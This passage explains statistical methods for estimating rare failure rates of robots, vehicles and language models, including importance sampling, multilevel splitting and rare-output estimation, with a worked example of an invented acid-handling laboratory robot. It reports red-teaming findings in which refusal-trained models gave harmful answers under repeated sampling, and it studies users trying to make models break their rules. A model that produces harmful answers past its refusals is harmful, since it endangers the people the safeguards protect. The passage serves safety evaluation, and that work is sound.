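The most practical part of the proposal is to verify mathematically whatever situations engineers can and use statistics only for the rest. Suppose engineers could prove that no critical deviation is possible in 99% of the laboratory's transfers. The rate in the remaining 1% would then need to be below only one in 10,000, which testers could establish with 30,000 trials drawn from that 1%, all without a critical deviation. If testers can set up those transfers on purpose, the trials would take the fleet about three weeks instead of six years. The saving depends on the proof holding for the real robot and on the 1% estimate being right. If such transfers turn out to make up 2% of the work, the bound on the overall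 rate doubles.

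## Simulations aimed at rare failures

A proof covering 99% of the laboratory's transfers would reduce testing by letting testers concentrate on the remaining 1%. With a simulator, they can concentrate on dangerous situations even without a proof. They can choose every situation and test it without spilling real acid, so they can run the situations most likely to go wrong far more often than these would arise in use. The raw share of failures then overstates the true rate, and importance sampling corrects this by weighting each result.

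### Weighting the results

Let P(x) be the operating distribution, which gives the probability that situation x arises in intended use. Let r(x) be the probability that the agent commits a critical deviation in that situation. The critical-deviation rate is

p = Σ P(x) r(x),

summed over all situations. The testers draw their situations from another distribution, Q, which favours the dangerous ones. This is the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

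p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × r(x).

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from Q, in which a critical deviation counts as w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. After n runs, the estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) fᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if run i contained a critical deviation and 0 if it did not. If a situation comes up 50 times as often in the test as in use, each failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

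This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests is exactly p. Situation x comes up with probability Q(x), the agent fails in it with probability r(x), and each failure adds P(x)/Q(x), so the situation contributes P(x)r(x) on average. The only condition is that Q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x)r(x) is, because a situation that never comes up in the test contributes nothing.

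The choice of Q does affect how far a single test is likely to land from p. The variance of one run's contribution is

Σ P(x)² r(x)/Q(x) − p².

When the sum is at its minimum, moving a little probability from one situation to another leaves it unchanged, so P(x)² r(x)/Q(x)² must be the same in every situation. The best Q is therefore proportional to P(x)√r(x). Uesato and colleagues derive this rule for tests where testers control the starting situation but not the chance events that follow.

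Suppose one transfer in 1,000 is hard, perhaps because two similar bottles stand side by side, and the agent fails in 1% of these and in one in a million of the others. The overall failure rate is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and hard transfers account for 91% of the failures. The square-root rule raises hard transfers' share of the test from 0.1% to about 9%. Failures become about 83 times as frequent in the test, but the variance of the estimated failure rate falls only about ninefold.

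The easy transfers explain the difference. Failures now have a weight of 0.011 in hard transfers and 1.1 in easy ones. Only one in a thousand failures in the test occurs in an easy transfer, but each of these changes the estimate a hundred times as much as a failure in a hard transfer, and together they account for 91% of the variance. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 10%, the testers need about 9.1 million runs by direct sampling and about 1.0 million by importance sampling. Making hard transfers even more common would increase the variance because fewer runs would be left for the easy ones.

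This method doesn't help if the agent has the same one-in-a-million chance of failing in every situation, because √r(x) is then constant and the best Q is the operating distribution itself. If such failures come from the agent's own random draws, the testers have to alter those draws instead. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model outputs as rare as one in a billion.

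If the testers control every source of chance, r(x) is always 0 or 1, and the best Q draws only values of x that lead to failure, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Every weight then equals p, so a single run gives p exactly. Constructing this Q would require knowing p and every way the agent can fail, so practical methods only approximate it.

The weights also depend on P(x), so any error in P(x) carries over to the estimate. If hard transfers make up two in 1,000 of the real work instead of the assumed one, the true rate is nearly twice the estimate. If the testers recorded the situations they ran, they can correct this by recomputing the weights with a better P, without repeating the runs, although the estimate may become less precise.

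### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

To use the square-root rule, testers need an approximation of r(x). They could train a classifier on many runs of the finished agent, but the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for a classifier to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues solved this with data from training, in what seems to be the first demonstration of importance sampling on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. An agent fails often early in training, and they assumed that it fails in much the same situations as the finished agent. They trained a neural network on episodes from training to predict failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed and, where it applied, how much random exploration the agent was using. They then used the network to predict the finished agent's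 failures.

Predictions that are too high by the same factor everywhere do no harm, even if the factor is large, because only their relative sizes determine Q. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h, where g describes the difficulty of the situation x and h the weakness of the agent. An error in h then cancels out. The weaker agents supply many examples from which to learn g.

To draw from Q, the tester draws a situation from the operating distribution and runs it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. Otherwise the tester discards it and draws again. The tester weights each failure by one divided by that square root and rescales the total by a constant estimated from many further draws. Only the runs take much time, because drawing a situation and computing a prediction are quick.

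Uesato and colleagues tried this in two simulated domains. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid with 21 joints had to stay standing from a random starting posture, and failed if its head dropped below a set height. They evaluated five agents in each domain.

They first measured how many episodes it took to find a single failure. They drew a batch of situations, ran the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated until the agent failed. For driving, the median was 5 episodes with the predictor and about 1,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it was 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The median reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The speedup was smaller because the predictor had to be trained. With training time included, finding a failure was 27 times faster for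 driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where the expected time fell from 77 hours to about 76 minutes.

A simpler method, restarting the agent from every situation in which it had failed during training, often beat random testing on the humanoid too. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoids, since an agent can learn to handle the exact situations it failed in and still fail in others.

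The saving in episodes was much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a single failure. Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The estimate took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving (a 14-fold saving) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34-fold). A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate of the rate has to account for all failures, even those in situations with a low predicted risk. Quoting the 3,100-fold figure as the saving in estimating the humanoid's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about 90.

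A 34-fold saving is still useful. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Of these, 36 never fell during random testing, so random testing gave no basis for choosing among them. The weighted estimates led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

The evidence for accuracy is good because the estimates were checked against direct sampling, with 5 million episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who could run such a check on every new agent would not need importance sampling. Without the check, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumption that weaker agents fail in similar ways. The drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues gives reason for caution about this assumption. Their training made the robot more likely to open the wrong drawer, so earlier versions of the robot provide fewer examples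 of that failure than the finished one.

Later work replaces parts of this method. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) combines a statistical model of the failure probability with a learned adversary that chooses the tests. In driving scenarios and a simulated lunar landing, it reports less bias than earlier methods with far fewer samples. Testers may also use a substitute for the agent to prepare a set of hard tests, but the substitute may not fail where the real agent does. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that corrects the substitute and the weights during testing.

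### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding some failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Developers need the first two to repair an agent, but a release decision that depends on a target failure rate requires the third. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method estimate this rate. Adaptive stress testing only finds failures, unless testers add a further step.

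Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation in engineering, divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. It needs a score for how close a run came to failure. For a robot carrying an open vial of acid, this could be the vial's greatest tilt. The testers simulate 1,000 journeys and keep the 100 with the most tilt. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, continue each copy from the tilted state with fresh random events, and again keep the 100 with the most tilt. If it takes six rounds to reach a spill, the estimated rate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

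This takes about 6,000 runs. If the runs in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and direct sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. But copies of the same run resemble one another, so the real error is larger. If neither the agent nor the simulator is random, a copy repeats the original, and the testers have to slightly change the starting situation instead.

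The cross-entropy method uses the same kind of score to improve a proposal distribution. As Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, the tester draws runs from the current proposal, sorts them by score, and temporarily counts a fixed fraction of the worst as failures. The tester then adjusts the proposal to make such runs more likely, taking their weights into account, and repeats these steps until the temporary failure threshold reaches the real one. The final estimate uses all the runs and their weights.

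Both methods depend on the score rising before the failure. Tilt works as a score for spills, but a robot that has misread a label may carry the wrong bottle upright. Uesato and colleagues did not compare their method with these two because their agents produced only a yes-or-no result. They worked without a score by learning from weaker agents.

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to control the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. The adversary maximises

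Σ log P(xₜ),

the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances xₜ, on the condition that the run ends in failure. The result is the most likely way for the system to fail, or an approximation of it. This is helpful to an engineer, because a failure that needs only ordinary gusts of wind deserves attention before one that needs five freak events in a row. But the probability of the likeliest failure cannot replace the rate. If it has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other sequences each have a tenth of that, the total is about one in 10,000.

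*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small drones. A failure meant two aircraft coming within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The trained adversary produced a failure 97% of the time. This rate measures how well the adversary works and does not directly indicate how often drones would nearly collide in use.

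In a separate toy problem, Lipkis and Agogino estimated the failure rate by using the adversary as a proposal distribution, mixing its disturbances with ordinary ones and weighting the results. For an object drifting off a runway, 10 million weighted runs gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. The exact value is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so direct sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. The result is impressive, but the problem was simple enough to solve with a formula.

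### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

In driving, most of the danger develops during the episode, as other cars brake or change lanes. The probability of an episode is a product over its time steps, so the weight is too:

w = Π P(uₜ | sₜ)/Q(uₜ | sₜ),

where uₜ is what the surrounding traffic does at step t and sₜ is the state of the road. Over many steps such products can become extremely small or large. A factor of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps, for instance, gives a weight of about one in 23,000. A proposal that alters the traffic slightly at every moment therefore gives very erratic estimates.

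Feng, Sun and colleagues avoid this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by leaving the traffic unchanged nearly all the time. They modelled natural traffic on recordings of real drivers. At critical moments, when a crash could follow within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. At all other moments, the factor in the product is 1.

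Training this network by ordinary reinforcement learning fails because almost no step is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the steps.

Feng and colleagues then counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Natural traffic required 190 million tests and the trained traffic an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, so here too the reduction in tests was much smaller than the increase in crashes. For drives of 25 kilometres, the number of tests fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. The trained traffic also worked for a second vehicle model without retraining. As a check,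 they ran 234 million episodes in natural traffic, and the results agreed with the weighted crash rates for each type of crash.

An earlier step in Feng and colleagues' work shows how training can make a proposal worse. Training penalised each crash according to its weight, because large weights make the estimate less certain, but did not penalise episodes without a crash. When the network learned only from its own episodes, it could improve its score by avoiding the crashes that were hardest to evaluate, and the estimated crash rate was then too low. The researchers corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

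Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln MKZ on two tracks, with virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each for natural traffic. These figures do not give the car's crash rate on public roads. The researchers simplified the traffic models because the realistic ones would still have required around 10,000 laps. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not include failures to see another vehicle. Only the virtual traffic used reinforcement learning, since the car ran conventional planning software.

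### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the laboratory's transfers also include a third kind of situation, which occurs in one transfer in 100,000. The agent always fails in it, but the predictor estimates the chance of failure at one in 100 million. The true overall failure rate is now about 2.1 in 100,000.

The testers make 100,000 runs using the square-root rule. They can expect an average of 91 failures in hard transfers, 0.09 in easy ones and 0.09 in the new kind. In about five out of six such tests, all the failures they see are in hard transfers. They then estimate a rate of about 1.0 in 100,000, which looks precise because its standard error is only about 10%, but is less than half the true value. If a failure of the new kind appears, its large weight raises the estimate to nearly six times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates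 balance the common underestimates.

Corso and colleagues observed this in an experiment with a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright against random pushes. It fell to the left or right about once in 51,000 runs. They trained a proposal by reinforcement learning and repeated the procedure ten times with 50,000 runs each. With a single proposal, the estimates were on average 51% too low and varied by only 2 percentage points, because the proposal tended to produce falls to only one side. With two proposals, each could cover one side, and the average error fell to 4%.

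*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared several methods on the pendulum and three larger simulations: a car approaching a pedestrian, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and an F-16 fighter that has to pull up before hitting the ground. True failure rates were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. The table gives the average error over ten repeats, as a percentage of the true rate, and the spread between repeats.

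| Method | Pendulum | Pedestrian | Aircraft collision | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | −39 ± 99 | +15 ± 36 | +30 ± 55 | +39 ± 88 |
| Cross-entropy method | −54 ± 5 | −22 ± 11 | −18 ± 50 | +63 ± 175 |
| Corso and colleagues | −41 ± 28 | −26 ± 55 | −91 ± 10 | −91 ± 45 |
| Delecki and colleagues | −4 ± 6 | −2 ± 13 | −5 ± 27 | +6 ± 10 |

Seven of the eight average errors in the two middle rows are negative. Entries with a large error and a small spread, such as −91 ± 10 for aircraft collisions, are the most misleading. The error of +63% for the F-16 shows that a poor proposal can also produce an overestimate when a few runs have very large weights. Delecki and colleagues' own method was much more accurate. It treats near-failures as partial failures while it learns, and it adjusts the disturbances to the current state of the system. But they could tell that it was better only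 by comparing it with 10 million runs of direct sampling, which was possible because all four systems fail often enough.

Without such a comparison, testers have to rely on diagnostics. The most common is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is the number of equally weighted runs that would carry about the same information. A low value shows that a few runs dominate the result. In the example with the third kind of situation, however, the value over all 100,000 runs is about 91,000, which looks excellent. Calculated over the failures alone, it is 91, the highest value possible for 91 failures. A single failure of the new kind would cut this to about 1.2, but by then the testers would already have found the problem.

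Testers can also build several proposals and compare their estimates. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one proposal is missing something. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the ten repeats with a single proposal on the pendulum agreed closely and were all badly wrong. Proposals from different teams, with different scores and training data, would be more informative, although they could still miss the same failures if everyone used the same simulator. Combining more proposals does not guarantee a better estimate. In a version of the pendulum test with discrete pushes, the cross-entropy method underestimated the rate by 51% with one proposal and by 62% with two.

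A third safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the operating distribution. If the proposal is

Q(x) = αS(x) + (1 − α)P(x),

where S is the distribution aimed at failures, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With half the runs drawn directly, no failure counts as more than two, so a surprise cannot distort the estimate as much. But the direct runs still have to find the surprise. In the laboratory example, 50,000 direct runs would include the third kind of situation in only about 39% of tests. Corso and colleagues found that adding direct sampling did not improve their estimates, possibly because it never produced a fall.

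Because this mixture limits the weights, it also permits a guarantee for a finite number of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that with confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)],

where N is the number of runs and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. A good proposal makes V small, which shrinks the middle term. The last term covers what the sample variance may have missed.

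In their test with a simulated quadrotor, the true failure rate was about 1.37%. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct sampling. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the guarantee still held because direct sampling made up 85% of the proposal. However, direct sampling is already practical when the failure rate is above 1%.

For the laboratory's target of one in a million, the guarantee requires more runs than direct sampling. At 95% confidence the last term is at least 8.6/N, so the testers would need more than 8.6 million runs even if none failed, compared with 3 million for direct sampling.

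A better formula might lower that number but cannot remove the underlying limit. P and Q both add up to one, so some situations must come up no more often in the test than in use. If failures occur only in those situations, importance sampling finds them no more easily than direct sampling does. So without some assumption about where the failures are, importance sampling cannot guarantee a lower upper bound than direct sampling with the same number of runs. The large savings of Uesato and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues depended on the failures being in situations that the proposal sampled more often. Direct sampling confirmed that they were in both cases.

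Testers can rely on a high estimate without this assumption. If the proposal misses some failures, the estimate is on average below p, and since it can never be negative, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times p. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on the rate with 95% confidence, however poor the proposal. If the laboratory's testers obtained an estimate of one in 10,000, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was at least one in 200,000, which is five times the target. That would be enough to reject the agent, provided the simulator and the operating distribution are accurate.

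## Estimating rare outputs of the language model

Importance sampling over situations does not help with failures that come from the agent's own random draws and are equally likely in every situation. When a language model makes those draws, testers know the exact probability of each one, whereas they never know the exact probability that a gripper will slip.

Suppose the invented laboratory's planner has read a request for 10 millilitres of acid and is about to write the volume. The network gives "10" a probability of 0.999999 and "100" a probability of one in a million. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the planner writes "10" every time. With random sampling, it writes "100" on average once in a million requests, even when the vial, lighting and wording are identical. If the wrong volume causes harm, errors at this one token are enough to reach the laboratory's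 limit of one critical deviation per million transfers.

Testers can compute the probability that the language model will write any given text, whereas they have to estimate the probability that a droplet will cling to a pipette by counting such events or modeling them. They can also compute the text's probability under an altered copy of the model that fails more often. The weights for importance sampling are the ratios of these two probabilities, so they are exact.

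Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the most probable token can still be wrong. Testing a model with greedy decoding also reveals little about how it will behave when its answers are sampled. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained by their developers to refuse such requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of this increase may have come from errors by the language model that judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

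### How small differences multiply

A language model writes a text y one token at a time, so the probability of the text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If testers draw texts from an altered copy q instead of the original p, each failing text counts as

w(y) = Π p(yₗ | y₁…yₗ₋₁) / q(yₗ | y₁…yₗ₋₁),

where the product runs over all L tokens. If the copy gives each token it writes 5% more probability than the original does, the weight is 0.087 after 50 tokens and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ after 500.

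Small weights do no harm if all failing texts have about the same weight, but weights vary more as texts get longer. For example, if the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size of 1,000 texts of 50 tokens is about 600. For a million texts of 1,000 tokens, it is only about 45.

Yang and colleagues, who developed Iterative Unalignment, separate the two sources of error. If μ is the true rate, r the share of the copy's texts that fail, and N the number of texts, then

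(standard error / μ)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The term (1 − r)/r shrinks as failures become common in the copy. χ² is zero if the copy makes every form of the failure more frequent by the same factor, and it grows if the copy increases some forms more than others. With 128 texts, half of them failures, the standard error is 9% of the rate when χ² is 0 and 125% when χ² is 100. The true rate does not appear on the right-hand side, so a one-in-a-billion failure is harder to estimate than a one-in-a-thousand failure only because it is harder to find a copy that makes all forms of it common. Testers cannot check from a copy's texts whether it does this, because a form that the copy hardly ever writes will be missing from them.

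### Making the failure frequent enough to measure

An altered copy serves only as a measuring instrument, and nobody deploys it.

Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A stronger alteration produces more failures but also makes the altered model differ more from the original, so they use a tenth of the requests to search for a setting that keeps the weights stable. They can also let the original model take over after the first few tokens, which makes all later ratios equal to one. With 1,000 texts per request, their estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. They put the overall saving at 10-fold to 20-fold and found a similar saving when measuring how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless questions.

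These counts can confirm rates only down to about one in 10,000. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a two-sided 95% interval of 2.5 to 560 in a million for the rate, and the comparison left out requests with a count of zero. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion for the model Phi-4, which no count supports.

Yang and colleagues could check much rarer events because they chose ones whose rate they could calculate in another way. In most of their tests, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in a continuation of at most 50 tokens, following a fixed prompt such as "Once upon a time". At every step of an ordinary text, the network computes the probability that the chosen token v comes next. Adding these probabilities until v first appears gives, on average, exactly the rate:

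μ = E[Σ p(v | y₁…yₗ₋₁) × 1{v has not yet appeared}].

Every ordinary text contributes to this average, even if v never appears in it. For the rarest events, close to one in a billion, the calculated rates had standard errors of about 1%.

Iterative Unalignment does not use this shortcut, since most failures involve more than one token. It trains the copy on a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, and penalises any departure from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the weights become uneven. Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, using 60 events with rates between one in a billion and one in ten million. With 128 texts from the trained copy, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate.

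For 50-token texts and event rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 texts to estimate a rate within a factor of ten, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Training took another 38,400 texts per event. With training included, the method reduced computation about 950-fold. Errors were larger on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Savings were also much smaller for events that required three tokens in any order. For the rarest of these, with a rate of 3.7 in a million, the method reduced computation about 11-fold. For three-token events more frequent than one in 10,000, it needed more computation than direct sampling.

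The shortcut may be more useful to a laboratory than the method it was meant to check. If the dangerous output is one known token, such as a command that opens a valve, testers can run the unaltered planner on ordinary requests and average the probability of that token, without waiting for it to appear. The average can still be too low if the token is likely only in a rare context that the runs did not reach. The shortcut does not work if the danger lies in a plan as a whole.

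Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the fact that developers often make a failure rare by further training, known as fine-tuning, and then have both versions of the model. The difference between the two versions' token probabilities defines a scale, α, on which the fine-tuned version is at −1 and the earlier version at 0. At settings above 0, the failure becomes more common than in either. The method, ALE, finds a suitable setting α* without judging any texts. Testers then draw one batch of texts at that setting, count the failures, and extrapolate to the version they care about, at setting β:

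P(β) ≈ P(α*) × exp[(β − α*)s].

The slope s comes from the same batch. It is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing texts change with α, calculated from the token probabilities.

The formula assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. In the paper's main example, a model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 texts failed. The fine-tuned version is 5.5 units away from this point, so an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of three.

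Of 41 estimates, all for short pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Testers can also reweight the same batch by importance sampling, and Reichherzer and colleagues compared this with extrapolation. In one task, where the fine-tuned version failed about 1.2 times in 10,000, the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high and the reweighted one was too low by a factor of nearly 80. None of the fine-tuned version's faulty programs appeared among the altered version's failures. The 95% interval for the reweighted estimate ran from 0.8% to 2% of the counted rate, so it gave no sign of the error. For the earlier version in the same task, most forms of the failure did appear, and extrapolation was too high by a factor of five, while reweighting was only 32% too high. A large disagreement between the two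 estimates is therefore a useful warning, but both can be wrong in the same direction, as in a second task, where the two estimates for one version of the model were too low by factors of 8 and 24.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. Its method comes from molecular simulation and resembles multilevel splitting. The method starts many texts with equal weights and pauses every few tokens to group them, at first by the model's internal state and later by a harmfulness score. It then copies texts in sparse groups and deletes texts in crowded ones until each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its texts. A poor grouping makes the estimate vary widely between runs but does not bias it.

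The rarest event in the main experiments was a toxic story from a model with 33 million parameters, which occurred at a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues repeated the estimate 40 times, using 14,336 texts each time. The two most efficient versions of the method gave averages within 5% of the true rate, but their single estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times that rate. Direct sampling with the same number of texts would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 times the true rate, so the method only halved the number of texts needed for the same precision. A version that grouped texts by the harmfulness score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

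The stored texts remain usable if testers later widen the definition of failure. This is an advantage because laboratories may well expand their lists of critical deviations after an accident. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, such stories became nearly seven times as frequent. Estimates from the stored texts were within about 2% of the new rate for versions that used the model's internal state. Two methods whose sampling was targeted at the old definition, one of them from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low.

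| Method | Outputs tested | Rarest rate checked | Accuracy | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | One reply to one request | About 1 in 10,000 | Mostly agreed with counts, using 10 to 20 times fewer texts | Internal activations |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 50 tokens after a fixed prompt | About 1 in a billion | Typically within a factor of 15 in 95% of estimates | Model weights, for training a copy |
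| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Short pieces of code | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 within a factor of three | Token probabilities of two versions |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Short stories and single replies | About 1 in 100,000 | Average within 5%, single estimates far apart | Internal state for the best versions |

Only Iterative Unalignment has evidence for probabilities at or below the laboratory's target of one in a million, and all the events it tested at that level were appearances of single tokens. A factor-of-15 error also matters for a release decision, because an estimate of one in ten million would leave open whether the planner met the target.

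### Rare inputs instead of rare draws

The methods above hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's sampled outputs go wrong. Other work estimates how often a prompt arises that makes the model fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, Alignment Research Center, 2025) removes random sampling by having the model always take the most probable next token. It then estimates the share of inputs for which that token is a particular target token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same set-up on transformers of one, two and four layers, for rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

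Some of Wu and Hilton's estimators search for inputs that trigger the target token and then reweight them. For the rarest tokens, they often find no such inputs and return an estimate of zero. Another estimator avoids this problem by splitting each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then combining every such part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 observed activations into a million artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is often false in real networks. According to Parulekar and Liu, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

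Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also criticise an earlier procedure for scoring such methods. It first adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which testers preparing a release don't know.

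These methods also need a precise description of the inputs. The reweighting methods require the probability of every input sequence, which is available for artificial text but not for a laboratory's camera images and handwritten labels.

A sample of real requests avoids that requirement, but it may leave out the worst ones. If F(τ) is the share of requests on which the model's failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Suppose one request in 10,000 carries a risk above 1%. The laboratory receives about 50 such requests a year, and together they produce at least half a critical deviation a year on average, which is the most the laboratory allows from all requests. A test on 1,000 requests would include no such request 90% of the time.

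Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore extrapolate from the highest risks in the sample. They convert each request's failure probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the upper tail:

ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the highest risk to expect among n requests. On this line, −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If the highest risk is one in a million among 1,000 requests and one in 10,000 among 10,000 requests, the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then about 0.2% for 100,000 requests and 1.7% for a million.

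The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data and on future requests coming from the same population. The failure probabilities used in it are also approximate. Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues thought repeated sampling required too much computation and instead used the probability of one handwritten harmful answer, although a model can express the same harmful content in many ways.

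Angell and colleagues applied 1 − F(τ)ⁿ to their own estimates. They had another model write 25 rewordings, with much the same meaning, of each of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 as a test set to predict the worst risks in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. But because the split was random, almost every request had rewordings in both parts. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new kinds of request.

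In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk across a population of users, a fraction η of whom are trying to make the model break its rules. They score each conversation by how close it is to known violations in the internal state of a safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and use subset simulation to estimate the probability of a high score. To convert this into the probability of a violation, they multiply it by precision/recall, where precision is the share of high-scoring conversations that are violations and recall is the share of violations that score high. They measure both on labelled conversations.

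For hostile shares of one in 1,000 or more, the average error was 2.6%. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the experiment cannot show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%. The estimate also depends on η, whose value Wang and colleagues assume. If nearly all violations come from hostile users, doubling η nearly doubles the rate. The method suits a live computer system open to the public better than a laboratory where only trained staff write the requests.

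### From one prompt to a whole episode

None of these experiments includes an agent that uses tools over many steps or moves a robot. Wang and colleagues come closest, with five-turn conversations. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first, and the other experiments ended after one short text or a single token.

In theory, the weights carry over well to agents. The probability of an episode is the probability of the starting situation, multiplied at every step by the probability of the agent's tokens and the probability of the environment's response. If an altered agent works in the same environment, the starting situation and the responses have the same probabilities for both agents, so they cancel and only the ratios of the token probabilities remain. Testers therefore don't need to know how likely a droplet is to cling, as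 long as they can run the environment. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the environment, but they have not tested it.

Running the environment is the difficult part. An altered agent that fails often would often spill acid on a real bench, so the runs have to take place in simulation, and the result is only as accurate as the simulator. Weighted ensemble sampling also requires a simulator because it copies partly finished runs, which can't be done with a physical experiment.

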